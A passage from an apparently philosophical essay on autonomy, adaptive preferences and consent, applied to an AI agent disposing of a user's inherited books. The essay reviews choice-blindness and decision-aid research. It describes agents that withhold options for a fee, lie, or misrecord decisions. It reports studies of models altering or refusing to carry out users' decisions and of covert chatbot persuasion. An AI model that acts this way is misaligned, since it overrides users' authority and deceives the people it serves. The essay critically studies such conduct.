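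Khader and Martha Nussbaum look instead at whether people can flourish. Khader is concerned with preferences that conflict with a person's basic flourishing, that formed in conditions bad for it, and that we would expect the person to give up in better conditions. Nussbaum relies on a list of central human capabilities, such as bodily health, and denies that satisfying a preference deformed by deprivation makes someone's life go well. But she accepts some adaptation, and Breakey notes her example of children who wish they could fly and are better off for getting over it. Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, objects that Nussbaum never clearly explains what an adaptive preference is, although the idea motivates much of her work.

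Flourishing is a useful test for an agent when the options it offers affect basic needs. A tenant might ask an agent to help him get through the winter, and the agent might offer to cut either his food budget or his heating without mentioning that he could claim help with the rent. If he says after a few months that he prefers small meals, Khader's account gives the agent a strong reason to reopen the question, even if he seems content. The account is of little use in Maria's case, because she will flourish about equally well whatever happens to the books. Someone also has to decide what flourishing requires, and a company that does this for millions of users could easily become paternalistic.

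Terlazzo (2016), in *Conceptualizing Adaptive Preferences Respectfully*, tries to avoid insulting the people whose preferences are in question. Her account sets requirements for the options a person has but not for which one she prefers, so a critic can say that someone's circumstances left her insufficiently autonomous without condemning the way of life she chose.

This suits menus well, because a designer controls the options and should not judge the choices people make among them. If every option the tenant sees is bad, the menu is flawed whichever one he picks. But selling, donating and keeping are a decent range of options for some inherited books, so Maria's menu would probably pass even though it left out what she would have liked best. The options she sees also differ from the options she has. She can still telephone the pupils herself, and the menu only makes her less likely to think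 of it.

### Enoch on injustice

John Stuart Mill condemned Mormon polygamy in *On Liberty* but thought the state should not forcibly stop it, partly because the women had entered into it voluntarily. Enoch argues that, whether or not Mill was right about the state, we also need to know how the women came to be willing and what their alternatives were. A woman may become a man's third wife because the only alternative in her community is to remain unmarried and be stigmatized for it. If so, she may be choosing the better of two bad options, and taking it away would leave her worse off. Her preference is adaptive only if she would choose to be a third wife even if she could have an equal marriage.

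If she would, Enoch does not think this affects her sovereignty, because she still has the last word. Refusing to take her choice seriously may itself violate her sovereignty. The problem concerns nonalienation, and he rejects several explanations of it before offering his own.

Structural theories like Frankfurt's test for conflict within the person. The wife who starves herself may have none, if she approves of her preference and is glad to have it. Enoch takes this lack of conflict as a sign of how deep the oppression goes. Christman's test has the same problem, because a sufficiently oppressed woman may not feel alienated from her preference however long she reflects.

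The content of a preference doesn't determine whether it is autonomous. Enoch argues that a wife could choose to go hungry out of pure love, in a society that didn't expect it of her, and her choice might be fully autonomous. And if someone used unjust means to replace a person's bad preferences with good ones, the new preferences would still lack autonomy.

The remaining option is to look at the history of the preference. A morally neutral theory of this kind would list influences such as coercion and manipulation. But the wife's community need not have coerced or manipulated her, and Enoch doubts that anyone can define these terms without relying on moral judgments. He also asks what the items on the list have in common. A defender of the endorsement view has the same trouble justifying a list of threats and lies.

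His own answer is that a preference is not autonomous, even if the person endorses it, when unjust conditions that violate her rights have shaped it in the appropriate way. He allows that preferences can fail to be autonomous for other reasons, so this is not a complete theory of autonomy. "In the appropriate way" excludes cases like that of a kidnap victim who comes to love playing a piano she finds in the room where she is held, and who still loves playing after her release. The kidnapping was unjust, but the injustice had nothing to do with why she came to love the piano.

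On this view, autonomy comes in degrees. The more serious the injustice, and the more it contributed to the preference, the less autonomous the preference is. A person can also make such a preference her own later, perhaps by endorsing it once she understands where it came from.

*When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?* (Pettigrew, 2024) offers a counterexample. A gay man in a homophobic society has always preferred to solve his problems alone. He cannot overcome the attacks and police intimidation by himself, so he reluctantly joins a group of activists. Over time, working with them becomes part of what gives his life meaning, and he would now choose it even if he could succeed alone. Oppression directly shaped this preference, but it would be strange to call his activism nonautonomous. Enoch might say that the man has made the preference his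 own. That is plausible, but then Enoch's view depends heavily on an exception that he admits he cannot fully account for.

Pettigrew also suspects that Enoch's criterion for autonomy is circular. A society might steer women towards caring roles and men towards selfish ones, and give everyone the moderate preferences that their roles will satisfy. Whether that society is unjust seems to depend partly on whether those preferences are autonomous, but on Enoch's criterion, whether they are autonomous depends on whether the society is unjust. There may then be no fact that settles either question.

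### When an agent withholds an option

Suppose Maria's agent does think of inviting the former pupils, but leaves it out of the options it offers her because the company earns a fee only from donations. Does this make her answer of "donate" nonautonomous by Enoch's criterion?

The criterion requires a violation of her rights, and to avoid circularity we must be able to identify that violation without first assuming that her answer lacks autonomy. Breaching an agent's legal duties of disclosure and loyalty is such a violation, at least by analogy. If we hold Maria's agent or its maker to those duties, leaving out the pupils to earn a fee wrongs her, whatever effect it has on her wants. The injustice need not be political or part of a social order, since Enoch counts a single lie to his musician as an injustice. If the agent left out the pupils because the idea never occurred to it, she loses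 just as much, but it probably didn't wrong her.

The wrong must also have shaped her preference, and in Maria's case it may not have. Enoch imagines that the fox was entitled to the grapes and could easily have reached them, but Aesop took them away for the sake of his story. If the fox then comes to prefer not having the grapes, his preference is nonautonomous. But Maria has no preference against inviting the pupils. She prefers donating to selling and keeping, and she might have ranked those three options the same way had the agent also offered the fourth.

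So the criterion doesn't cover the ordinary case in which an agent withholds an option. Enoch's point that people consent to one thing rather than another fits this case better, because Maria's choice among three options doesn't excuse the agent for hiding a fourth. If the agent still has the books, it should tell her about the pupils and ask again.

The criterion does apply to the version of the case in which Maria asked about the pupils, if the agent could have invited them but told her otherwise to protect the fee. She then persuaded herself that the library was better anyway. Her preference changed because the agent's lie made the option seem closed, as the fox's did when it couldn't reach the grapes. The injustice is small compared with those Enoch has in mind, but it may be almost the whole cause of her new preference. Her consent to the donation may therefore lack full force, even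 if she gives it warmly.

That doesn't entitle the agent to overrule her and start writing to the pupils. For Enoch, an unjust history weakens one reason not to interfere with someone's choice but doesn't give a reason to interfere, and Maria's sovereignty is still at stake. The agent should admit that it could have arranged the visits, explain why it said otherwise, and give her time to think before the van comes. If she still prefers the library once she knows this, she may have made the preference her own.

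## The view that wants formed with help can be fully one's own

When the agent admits that it misled Maria and gives her time to think, it is helping her make up her mind. People often work out what they want by talking with others, and doctors have long acted on answers their own questions helped produce. The tests so far, however, have mostly treated the agent's part in Maria's answer as something to excuse or correct.

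### Relational autonomy

Feminist philosophers developed relational theories of autonomy partly because older theories seemed to admire the "self-made man" who needs nobody, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* explains. Jennifer Nedelsky argued in 1989 that what enables people to be autonomous is "not isolation, but relationships" with parents, teachers, friends and loved ones.

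Some of these theories are about what causes autonomy. A child learns to weigh reasons and trust her own judgment because adults talk with her, and she may never learn if her family mocks her opinions. Other theories make a person's circumstances part of the definition of autonomy. Marina Oshana holds that people are autonomous only if they have real power over the important matters in their lives, so a medieval serf lacked autonomy even if he was content. Critics worry that definitions like this invite paternalism, a charge Humphries (2025) tries to answer in *Defending Relational Autonomy*. Maria's case requires only the claim about what causes autonomy.

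Diana Meyers describes autonomy as a set of skills for discovering, defining and directing oneself, and thinks that an authentic self emerges as people use them. If Meyers is right, Maria's answer can be authentic even if it doesn't reveal a hidden preference about the books, because she may be defining herself a little as she types.

Meyers's examples of good help come from education programmes about female genital cutting. One programme invited women to explore their feelings about their sexuality. Another asked participants to imagine the lives of women who share their religion but belong to other cultures. The organisers presumably had their own opinion of the practice, but their questions gave the women more to think about.

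Carolyn McLeod describes the opposite case. Anna miscarries at six weeks, and the people around her don't sympathise with her grief. Women in her position often hear that the miscarriage was "a blessing in disguise". McLeod thinks such responses leave them less able to trust their own sense of what they feel, and so less autonomous.

An agent could help Maria recognize what she cares about or lead her to dismiss it. If it asks whether there is anything on the shelves she would hate to lose, she may remember the notes her father wrote in the margins. If it then replies that scans take up less room, she may decide that it is silly to care about the notes.

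### Answering for an answer

Relational theorists still have to explain which answers are Maria's own when someone has helped her with them. Andrea Westlund's proposal suits new answers especially well. She argues that autonomous people are disposed to hold themselves answerable for the commitments that guide their actions, and feel they owe a response when someone fairly challenges one.

Lee (2022) retells two of Westlund's cases in *Dialogical Answerability and Autonomy Ascription*. A friend asks the Deferential Wife, a character Westlund takes from Thomas Hill, why she has agreed to move for her husband's job when it will disrupt her own life. She "casts about for things to say", and finally says she just wants him to have what he wants. The Anti-Feminist also believes wives should defer to their husbands, but when someone asks her why, she defends the belief from her religion and is willing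 to go on arguing. Westlund considers the Anti-Feminist autonomous but not the Deferential Wife, although the two might live in much the same way.

Suppose Maria types "donate", and the agent asks whether she has thought of keeping the books her father wrote in. She replies, "I'll keep two or three, but he'd have wanted people to read the rest." On Westlund's account, this decision can still be her own even though she hadn't thought of the reason a minute earlier, because people can hold themselves answerable for a decision they have only just made. But if Maria can only say "You suggested it", and gives the same answer to every further question, she is treating the agent much as the Deferential Wife treats her husband.

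Delegating the decision is different, as when Maria says that she is busy, doesn't much mind, and trusts the agent to choose. In *Reply to Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar* (2011), Westlund allows that someone committed to deferring to others may still hold herself answerable for that commitment.

Maria's want can be her own even if she can't defend it successfully. Westlund describes answerability as a stance that includes some humility about whether one could ultimately defend one's commitments. She also thinks that most people have deep values that nobody has ever challenged, and that those values can still be their own. An agent therefore doesn't need to make Maria defend her plan before it books a van.

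The agent can't observe Maria's stance. It can only ask another question, and she may construct a reason in reply just as she constructed her earlier answer. Perhaps she thought of her father's wishes only because she had to say something.

Some people also dislike explaining themselves. Ingra Schellenberg described a patient called Betty, who refused a potentially life-saving skin graft and seemed to think it unreasonable for anyone to ask her why. Westlund concluded that Betty was not governing herself in refusing. Lee is uneasy about this conclusion because socially vulnerable people may be especially likely to find such questions threatening. Westlund replies that only legitimate challenges call for a response, and that people can respond without arguing, for example by showing that they intend to think about the challenge. Even so, an AI agent shouldn't conclude that a customer who types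 "just do it" hasn't consented.

### Does it matter that a program is asking?

For Westlund, a challenge is legitimate only if the relationship between the two people makes sense of it. It should be clear why your reasons matter to your critic, and they should matter in a way the critic can expect you to care about. Maria's brother could legitimately ask why she is giving the books away, but a stranger in the supermarket probably couldn't.

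The agent is about to dispose of the books on her instructions, so it makes sense for it to ask about the ones with notes in them, but not to ask why she wasn't closer to her father. It is less clear whether anything matters to the agent in the way Westlund has in mind.

Benson (2011), in *Narrative Self-Understanding and Relational Autonomy*, says that people can hold themselves answerable only if they regard themselves as competent and worthy to answer. In the same symposium, John Christman writes that if the point of answering for our values is to check that we have good reasons for them, a machine "cleverly programmed" to ask the right questions would be enough. He means this as an objection, because answerability would then have no essential connection with other people.

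Westlund replied that a deeply deferential person may be able to examine objections but have no sense that she ought to. But Westlund also accepts that the critics people answer to may be imaginary, so her account allows for a program to ask the question. Maria may owe the agent nothing, but its question can remind her of her brother, who might reasonably want to know what became of their father's library.

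### Deep oppression

Westlund thinks her answerability account can handle cases where people's oppression goes so deep that nothing in them objects to it, because it makes autonomy depend on how people respond to others. Enoch says in a footnote that he doesn't think this succeeds, but doesn't give his reasons there.

The wife who starves herself could easily tell a visitor that her sons do heavy work, that her mother lived the same way and that she is proud to do so too. She could go on answering for as long as the visitor asked questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people who have embraced oppressive norms are often confident enough to defend them. Lee likewise warns that being articulate can hide the influence of oppression.

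Westlund has two replies. Oppression often damages answerability, perhaps more often than we would like to think, and in those cases her account also finds a loss of autonomy. Where the person is still answerable, Westlund accepts that she is autonomous, because someone who is open to rethinking her values is not simply controlled by them. Anyone who shares Enoch's view of the starving wife will find the second reply hard to accept. The wife's openness means that she might change her mind, but it doesn't make up for the injustice that shaped what she wants. Pisani (2024), in *The Communicative Dimension of Personal Autonomy*, also resists making answerability the only test of autonomy.

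Maria's case raises a smaller version of the problem, though nobody is oppressing her. If an agent gives her a persuasive argument for donating, she can repeat it when her brother asks why she donated, so she will sound answerable whether the agent informed her or steered her.

### What decision aids do to patients' choices

Researchers have tested this kind of help most thoroughly in medicine. A patient decision aid sets out a decision, gives evidence about the options, and helps patients clarify how much each option's features matter to them. For example, a man considering a prostate cancer test might rate how much he would mind a false alarm.

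The current Cochrane review, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), covers 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants and 71 decisions. The trials compared decision aids with usual care, which could mean general information or no help at all. People who used an aid scored 11.9 points higher out of 100 on knowledge. They were also clearer about their personal values and less likely to leave the decision to a clinician. They regretted their decisions about as much as people who received usual care.

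The reviewers also found that patients with an aid were 1.75 times as likely to make a choice that matched their informed values. This result came from 21 trials, and the reviewers rated it as moderately certain. If 40 out of 100 patients made a matching choice under usual care, about 70 would do so with an aid.

The result on knowledge is easy to interpret, because the facts about an operation don't depend on how anyone asks about them. A match between choice and values is harder to interpret if the aid helped to form the values.

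Suppose a decision aid about knee surgery emphasizes the painful weeks of recovery. A patient who has never ranked her priorities may come to say that avoiding pain matters most to her, and decline the operation. If the aid had emphasized being able to walk to the shops again, she might have said that mobility matters most, and agreed to it. In both cases her choice matches her stated values, but the aid may have influenced both the values and the choice.

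A match between a patient's stated values and their choice is still worth having, since a patient who agrees to surgery while saying that nothing would be worth the pain has probably misunderstood something or given in to somebody. But a high rate of matching can't show that a decision aid is even-handed, because the aid may have changed the values themselves. Researchers could test for this by randomly assigning patients to use the aid or not, then comparing what the two groups say they value. A clear difference would suggest that the aid had this effect. Some of that change might be healthy, since people can reasonably revise their priorities when they learn new facts.

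People still accept the consent of patients who use decision aids. A patient who spends an hour with a good aid before signing the form gives better consent than one who signs it hurriedly in the corridor, even if she formed her priorities during that hour.

### Supported decision-making

Disability law goes further by giving authority to decisions that a person might never have reached alone. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and obliges states to give them access to the support they may need to exercise that capacity. *General comment No. 1 (2014)*, the authoritative reading of the article by the Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, calls on states to replace substitute decision-making with supported decision-making.

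Under substitute decision-making, someone else decides for the person. The Committee applies the term to systems that remove a person's legal capacity, even for a single decision, that let others appoint a decision-maker against the person's will, or that base decisions on what others believe to be the person's objective best interests. Under supported decision-making, someone the person trusts might explain the options in plain language and talk through the consequences, but the person decides. For instance, a man with an intellectual disability might work out with his sister's help that he wants a flat near a bus route. He may never have thought about buses until she asked how he would get to work, but the decision to take the flat is still his.

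When supporters can't find out what a person wants, even after significant efforts, the Committee requires them to use the "best interpretation of will and preferences" instead of a judgment about best interests. They would look at what the person has said and done, and ask people who know the person well.

This standard resembles hypothetical consent, which suits someone who can't answer, but Maria can. It would also give a supporter little guidance if Maria had never thought about the books, because several choices might suit her equally well and the supporter would in effect be deciding for her.

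Article 12 also requires safeguards to keep support free of conflicts of interest and undue influence. The law allows helpers to affect what people decide, but regulates how they do it.

### Does a graver choice need a better answer?

Many doctors and courts begin by asking whether a person is competent to make a decision. In *Deciding for Others* (1989), Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock argued that the more harm a patient's choice can be expected to do her, the better she must understand it and reason about it to count as competent. They wanted to balance respecting patients' decisions against protecting their well-being. A slightly confused patient might therefore be competent to accept a safe, life-saving antibiotic but not to refuse it.

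Mark Wicclair objected in 1991 that this confuses danger with difficulty. How risky a choice is does not determine how hard it is to understand. It is also odd to say that someone understands the antibiotic well enough to accept it but not well enough to refuse it, since she is considering the same facts in both cases. A doctor could use such a standard to overrule patients whenever he disagreed with their choice. The Committee goes further than Wicclair and rejects any use of mental capacity tests to deny people legal capacity.

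Tom Beauchamp and James Childress suggest a compromise in their textbook of biomedical ethics. They think a greater risk calls for stronger evidence that the patient is competent, but not for a higher level of competence.

Maria's agent might sort the books or give them to the charity. If it sorts them badly, someone can put them back in an afternoon, but once the charity has passed them on, Maria is unlikely to see them again. By Buchanan and Brock's standard, a one-word answer she gives when tired might be enough to authorize sorting the books but not donating them.

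The agent should treat the two tasks differently, but not because Maria might be incompetent to donate. She is a capable adult, and giving books to a charity is easier to understand than most ways of cataloguing them. Wicclair's objection also applies to an agent that accepts "keep" at once but questions "donate" until she gives up.

The compromise about evidence applies better here. If Maria typed "donate" carelessly, the mistake does her little harm while the agent is only sorting, but it may do a great deal once the van has left. So before booking the van, the agent should check that it has understood her and tell her that the donation is final. If she confirms, the agent has her permission, even if it would have advised her to keep the books.

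### Where the comparison may fail

Doctors have professional duties towards the people they question. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Beauchamp and Childress hold that health professionals must disclose information and foster autonomous decision-making, as well as refrain from controlling patients' decisions. A doctor who seriously neglects these duties can lose the right to practise. An AI agent has no licence to lose, and a company that builds one may owe its users much less than a doctor owes a patient.

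Helpers also have their own interests. Some surgeons, for example, earn more when they operate, but a patient can ask for a second opinion, and relatives often have views too. If Maria's agent suggests an answer and then raises the only objections she hears, she has had just one outside perspective, and it may come from a company that earns a fee from donations.

One system may also question very many people. If a million heirs ask the same agent about inherited books, and one warm sentence moves 5% of them from keeping the books to donating them, that sentence redirects 50,000 collections. Sisters and neighbours influence people too, but some favour donating and others favour keeping, so their influences partly cancel out.

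On the other hand, a company with a million users, unlike a sister, can test its wording in a randomised trial, as researchers do with decision aids.

### How well the agent helped in the four conversations

An agent that keeps a false record ignores the decision Maria has already made rather than helping her decide. *Relational Autonomy and Practical Authority* treats the power to give permission as depending partly on other people's recognition, so ignoring someone's use of it compromises their autonomy. Maria would probably pass Westlund's test, since she can say why donating is a good idea. But she would be answering for a decision the agent mistakenly attributed to her, so the agent still has to correct the record and ask again.

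A slanted question is more like ordinary help. Maria's sister might also have mentioned that families like to pass books on, and nobody would say that this took the decision away from Maria. Her permission is therefore still valid after an honest remark, even if no one challenges her answer. But a good helper would also have given her the case for keeping the books, and the agent can still do so before the van comes.

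The three buttons give Maria little help in choosing. She can answer for preferring to donate the books rather than sell or keep them, so the agent may donate them. A good helper would still have asked whether she had anything else in mind.

Maria's answer to the neutral question is her own, and the agent may act on it. But a relational theorist would not consider this the best of the four conversations she could have had. Three plain options in random order don't push her in any direction, but they give her little to think about. If the agent had asked whether anyone who knew her father might like one of his books, the question would have influenced her more, and she might have thought of his pupils.

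## What experiments show about endorsement and about AI influence on wants

In the conversation with the false record, Maria types "keep", but the next morning she approves of a donation and gives a reason for it. Psychologists have been getting people to make much the same mistake for two decades, beginning with experiments that used photographs of strangers.

### Swapped faces

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, describe a method they first used in 2005. An experimenter shows someone two photographs of women's faces, asks which is more attractive, then hands over the chosen photograph and asks the person to explain the choice. In some rounds the experimenter uses a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, reports that people in the original experiment noticed only 13% of these swaps at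 the time. When they missed a swap, they would explain why they preferred a face they had just turned down. The researchers call it choice blindness when people fail to notice that a choice attributed to them is not the one they made, and often defend it.

The 2013 paper examines what happens next. Forty people, mostly students, chose between 15 pairs of faces, and the experimenter swapped three of each person's choices. Participants noticed a third of the 120 swaps, counting those who said only at the end that something had seemed odd. In a second round, they chose between the same pairs again, without any swaps.

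| What happened in the first round | Chose the same face again in the second |
|---|---|
| No swap | 93% |
| Swap that the person noticed | 83% |
| Swap that the person did not notice | 44% |

After most of the unnoticed swaps, people later chose the face they had originally rejected. The extra time they had spent looking at that face doesn't seem to explain this. In a second experiment, 20 people who held a rejected face for ten seconds, knowing they had rejected it, later stuck to their first choice 78% of the time. Another 20 people, whose choices the experimenter had secretly swapped, did so 62% of the time. Johansson and colleagues conclude that believing you made a choice can shift your preference towards it, even if you never made it.

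If Maria is like these people, the agent's summary could give her the want it wrongly attributes to her. Her approval would then be poor evidence of what she typed the day before.

The same results are fairly encouraging about constructed answers, though. The participants had presumably never seen these women before, so they formed their preferences on the spot, yet they made the same choice again 93% of the time when nobody interfered. Memory may account for part of that, since both rounds took place in one session. Still, a preference formed seconds earlier can apparently be quite steady and also easy for someone else to reverse.

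### Swapped political answers

In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) tried the trick on political opinions. People might be expected to know they hold these, whereas few care much which of two strangers is better looking. The researchers asked 150 people on a Swedish university campus, 140 of whom they kept in the analysis, to rate 12 political statements on a tablet, including one about whether the state should take schools back from local authorities. The program then secretly moved two of each person's answers to the other side of the scale, so that someone who had agreed now seemed to disagree.

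An experimenter went over four of the answers with each participant, including the two reversed ones. Half the participants only had to confirm what their answers were, and the other half also had to explain them. Everyone could press a button to change an answer, and the experimenter pointed this out to anyone who hesitated.

Participants corrected 134 of the 277 answers that the program had reversed (48%). A few minutes later they rated the same statements on paper. People who had caught the error hardly changed their views. Where participants had accepted a reversal, 73% of their new ratings were on the opposite side from their original view, and 41% still were a week later, compared with 11% and 12% for answers that the program had left alone.

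Giving reasons made the shift larger. On a 100-point scale, people who had confirmed a reversed answer without explaining it moved about 17 points further towards it than people who had corrected theirs. Those who had explained it moved about 10 points further still. A second experiment with 232 people reproduced these results. People who did better on a short reasoning test corrected more of the reversals, but people more involved in politics did not.

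A reversed answer could therefore pass several of the tests philosophers have proposed. People accepted it and often had no wish to change it. Some still held the new view a week later, so its stability didn't show that it had originally been theirs. They could also answer for it, as Westlund requires, at least when they were simply asked why.

An agent checking a record should probably not ask Maria why she decided to donate. Showing her the word she typed would be much safer. In the Swedish experiment, people who had to explain their answers corrected slightly more of the reversals than the others (53% against 44%), but the difference could be due to chance. When they missed a reversal, explaining the reversed answer made them more attached to it.

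Answers that people form only when asked may be especially easy to misreport without their noticing. Participants were most likely to correct misreports of answers that were both extreme and confident. Their confidence averaged 70 out of 100 for the answers they corrected and 56 for those they didn't. Maria had no opinion about the books until the agent asked, and a night has passed since then. She may well remember an answer about her own father's library better than a rating of school policy. But if she only slightly preferred to keep the books, she might not notice a misreport.

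### Did the choice change, or only the person's account of it?

Philosophers have read these results in two ways. On one reading, the person claims a choice they didn't make and a preference they don't have. On the other, their preference has changed by the time they explain why they like the second face, so they report it correctly. But they don't know that they chose the other face a moment ago, or what made them switch.

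If the preference has changed, people should choose the new face when they see the pair again. In the 2013 experiment, they did so after 45 of the 80 unnoticed swaps. After the other 35, they chose the original face again, which fits the first reading better, though their preference may have changed and then changed back. Each reading may be right about some people.

If the first reading is right, Maria still wants to keep the books, and the agent would be acting against both her wishes and her instruction if it gave them away. If the second is right, she now wants to donate them, and the agent would be doing what she wants, although it accidentally caused her to want it.

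On either reading, the agent has to tell her that she typed "keep". If her preference hasn't changed, she will probably be annoyed and cancel the van. If it has, she may say that she would rather donate after all, and the agent could then act on her answer.

Johansson and colleagues disagree with those who conclude from choice blindness that people have no real preferences and will defend whatever someone hands them. An earlier study found that people noticed only about half the reversals of their moral opinions, but it would be strange to conclude from this that half of Sweden has no views on the most prominent moral issues of the day.

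The experiments support the narrower conclusion that someone can accept an answer, and give good reasons for it, without having given that answer. This is a strong reason not to let an agent rely on Maria's approval of a false record, but it isn't an objection to the neutral conversation, where Maria types "donate" and the agent records "donate". The participants went wrong because someone misled them about what they had chosen, which doesn't happen to Maria when her answer is simply new.

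### Swapped AI responses

Wu applied the method to the human feedback used to train AI. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of AI responses, and developers use their choices to train a model towards the kind of response people prefer. Wu recruited 50 people online to make such comparisons. Four times for each person, the page that asked for their reasons showed the response they had rejected, labeled as the one they had selected.

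Participants detected 9% of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One of them had picked a response saying that Lucifer is called the morning star because the planet Venus became associated with the Devil. The page then showed the other response, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet. The participant praised it for being "specific and accurate".

The low rate is not very surprising. These were strangers' questions, and the choice made no difference to the participants' own lives. Many of the comparisons were probably close, since participants agreed with the labels already in the dataset only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Wu takes the results to show that feedback of this kind depends heavily on how developers collect it. The results show that people would rarely catch a recording error, but they are weaker evidence about whether the original choices were any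 good, because participants never made the same comparison twice.

Forty percent of participants showed some awareness that something was wrong, and nine who had never objected to the trick could describe it afterwards. People may let an error pass because they doubt their memory or want to finish. If Maria doesn't respond to a summary that misstates her decision, the agent shouldn't assume from her silence that she has read it and agreed.

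Wu also ran a similar test on 15 language models, calmly telling each one that it had preferred the response it had in fact rejected. Nine accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. Unlike the people in the experiment, the models could check the conversation. When the first reply contained only a choice, with no reasons, some models accepted the false statements much more often. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 52%. Newer models have replaced these, but the result is a reason for an agent to keep Maria's own message in its records and not just the label "donate".

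### When the assistant carries out a different decision

An assistant can also remember an instruction correctly and then carry out something else. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, tested how people respond when this happens. 360 people managed an imaginary $10,000 investment in a start-up with the help of a scripted assistant. They first used the assistant to write a letter supporting the company. When the lead investor withdrew $6,000, they all chose to withdraw too and told the assistant to write a letter cancelling their investment.

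What the assistant did next depended on the group. Four of the six groups are relevant here:

| What the assistant did | Sent the cancellation | Sent a suspension letter | Sent nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the cancellation letter | 88% | 0% | 12% |
| Questioned the decision in neutral terms | 55% | 0% | 45% |
| Offered to give its view or go straight ahead | 61% | 0% | 39% |
| Wrote a letter that only suspended the investment | 12% | 75% | 13% |

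In the last group, the screen showed the whole letter but did not indicate that it differed from the request. Forty-five of the 60 people sent it. They rated this assistant as no more inclined to question their decision than the one that had obeyed.

Of those 45 people, 11 said afterwards that they intended to cancel. Their case is easy to judge. The letter did something they didn't want, and they had presumably misread it, so their pressing "send" carries no more authority than Maria's reply to the false summary.

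The other 34 said that they intended to suspend the investment. They may have read the letter and liked the idea, in effect accepting a suggestion from the assistant. Or they may have sent the letter without noticing the decision in it and then adopted that decision as their own, like the people who came to prefer the swapped face. Yang asked about their intentions only after they had sent the letter, so the experiment can't show which happened. Some of them would have come to favour suspension anyway, since 43% of the people whose assistant simply obeyed also did.

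Yang found real models doing something similar. In one test, a simulated executive talked through a personnel decision with each of six models and then asked for a message that reversed it. Of the 197 messages the models produced, 71 contained changes that nobody had asked for, mostly apologies and softer wording.

A second test is closer to Maria's situation because the simulated user, a founder, formed a decision with the model's help, as Maria does. The founder discussed a stock market listing with the model, decided during the conversation to keep the company private, and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 replies carried out that decision. In 45 the model withheld the email, and in 36 it wrote one that only paused or delayed the listing. The scenarios differed in other ways, so Yang's results don't show that the models ignored the decision because it was new. But they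 do show a danger that an agent that treats recent decisions as provisional may overrule people who have made up their minds.

That result favours the endorsement view, at least as a guide to what an agent may do when it doubts its principal. The founder had the authority to decide and had already done so. A model that thought the listing was a good idea could say so, but it had no authority to put a different decision in the email.

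### Messages that people later disowned

Yang's participants were playing a part, whereas Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary use of AI in *Who's in Charge?*. They used language models to screen and rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025, and did not read the conversations themselves.

The researchers measured action distortion potential, which occurs when a user largely hands over actions or decisions that involve their values. In some severe cases, people asked for word-for-word romantic messages, with emojis and advice on how many hours to wait before sending them. Severe cases made up between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 conversations. The researchers also found signs in 0.018% of conversations (about 1.8 in 10,000) that the user had then acted against their own values. Some of these users had sent a message the AI wrote and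 came back to say things like "it wasn't me". The true figure is probably higher, since people who regret a message may never return to tell the chatbot.

Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that handing a decision over to an AI isn't the same as having it distorted. A shy man who asks for help with a text message may know exactly what he wants to say. The researchers measured the potential for distortion, rather than distortion itself, mainly because a transcript rarely shows what the user's values are.

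This makes the study less useful for testing theories of authenticity than it first appears. The study assumes that people have authentic values, which it describes as deep principles that guide them across many situations, and it counts departures from those values. It was not meant to cover someone like Maria, who has no deep principle for the agent to override on the day when nothing she cares about is relevant to the books.

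Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate set of conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that relies on users' immediate ratings could train its AI to take over more of their decisions. The researchers add that the ratings might reflect a real wish to defer, and some people surely do want someone else to choose. But a person who approves a message now and disowns it next week may still have authorised it, and been wrong to. To conclude that the approval was worthless, one would need to know what went wrong when they agreed.

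Earlier research that Yang reviews found that slanted writing assistants shifted both the opinions people expressed in their text and their attitudes afterwards. This resembles the Swedish experiment, in which people moved towards a view after putting it into their own words.

### Hidden arguments and open ones

The disclosure test treats an influence as suspect if it has to stay hidden to work. Hidden influence might be especially powerful, because people can't resist what they don't notice. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this possibility with 3,160 people.

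In one experiment, the first group used a chatbot that argued against the user's existing view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, without disclosing that it was doing so. A second group used an ordinary chatbot. A third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's opinions vary. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects equal shifts of 1 percentage point for the hidden persuasion and 21 for the open conversation.

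The gap doesn't prove that hiding an argument weakens it, because the two groups also differed in how much persuasion they received. People in the open conversation got the full case in one sitting. The hidden version argued only when people brought up economic policy, which most people probably don't do very often with a chatbot.

Some of the larger effect would also fade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36% to 42% of the shift from a persuasive conversation remained a month later. If the same were true here, 21 points would fall to 8 or 9, still far more than 1.

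The size of an effect doesn't matter to Colburn's argument, since a commitment can have the fault he describes even if the influence behind it changed only one person's mind. It is less clear that the hidden chatbot influenced people covertly in his sense, because it hid its purpose but showed its arguments on the screen. Someone it persuaded could discover the purpose and reply that the argument was still a good one. The filmgoer in the ice-cream case could not reply this way, because the frames contained no argument.

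The open conversation is more awkward for anyone who thinks covertness is the only possible problem. It had by far the larger of the two effects, and by that standard there is nothing wrong with that. One can accept this and say that people ought to change their minds when they hear a good argument from someone who is openly arguing.

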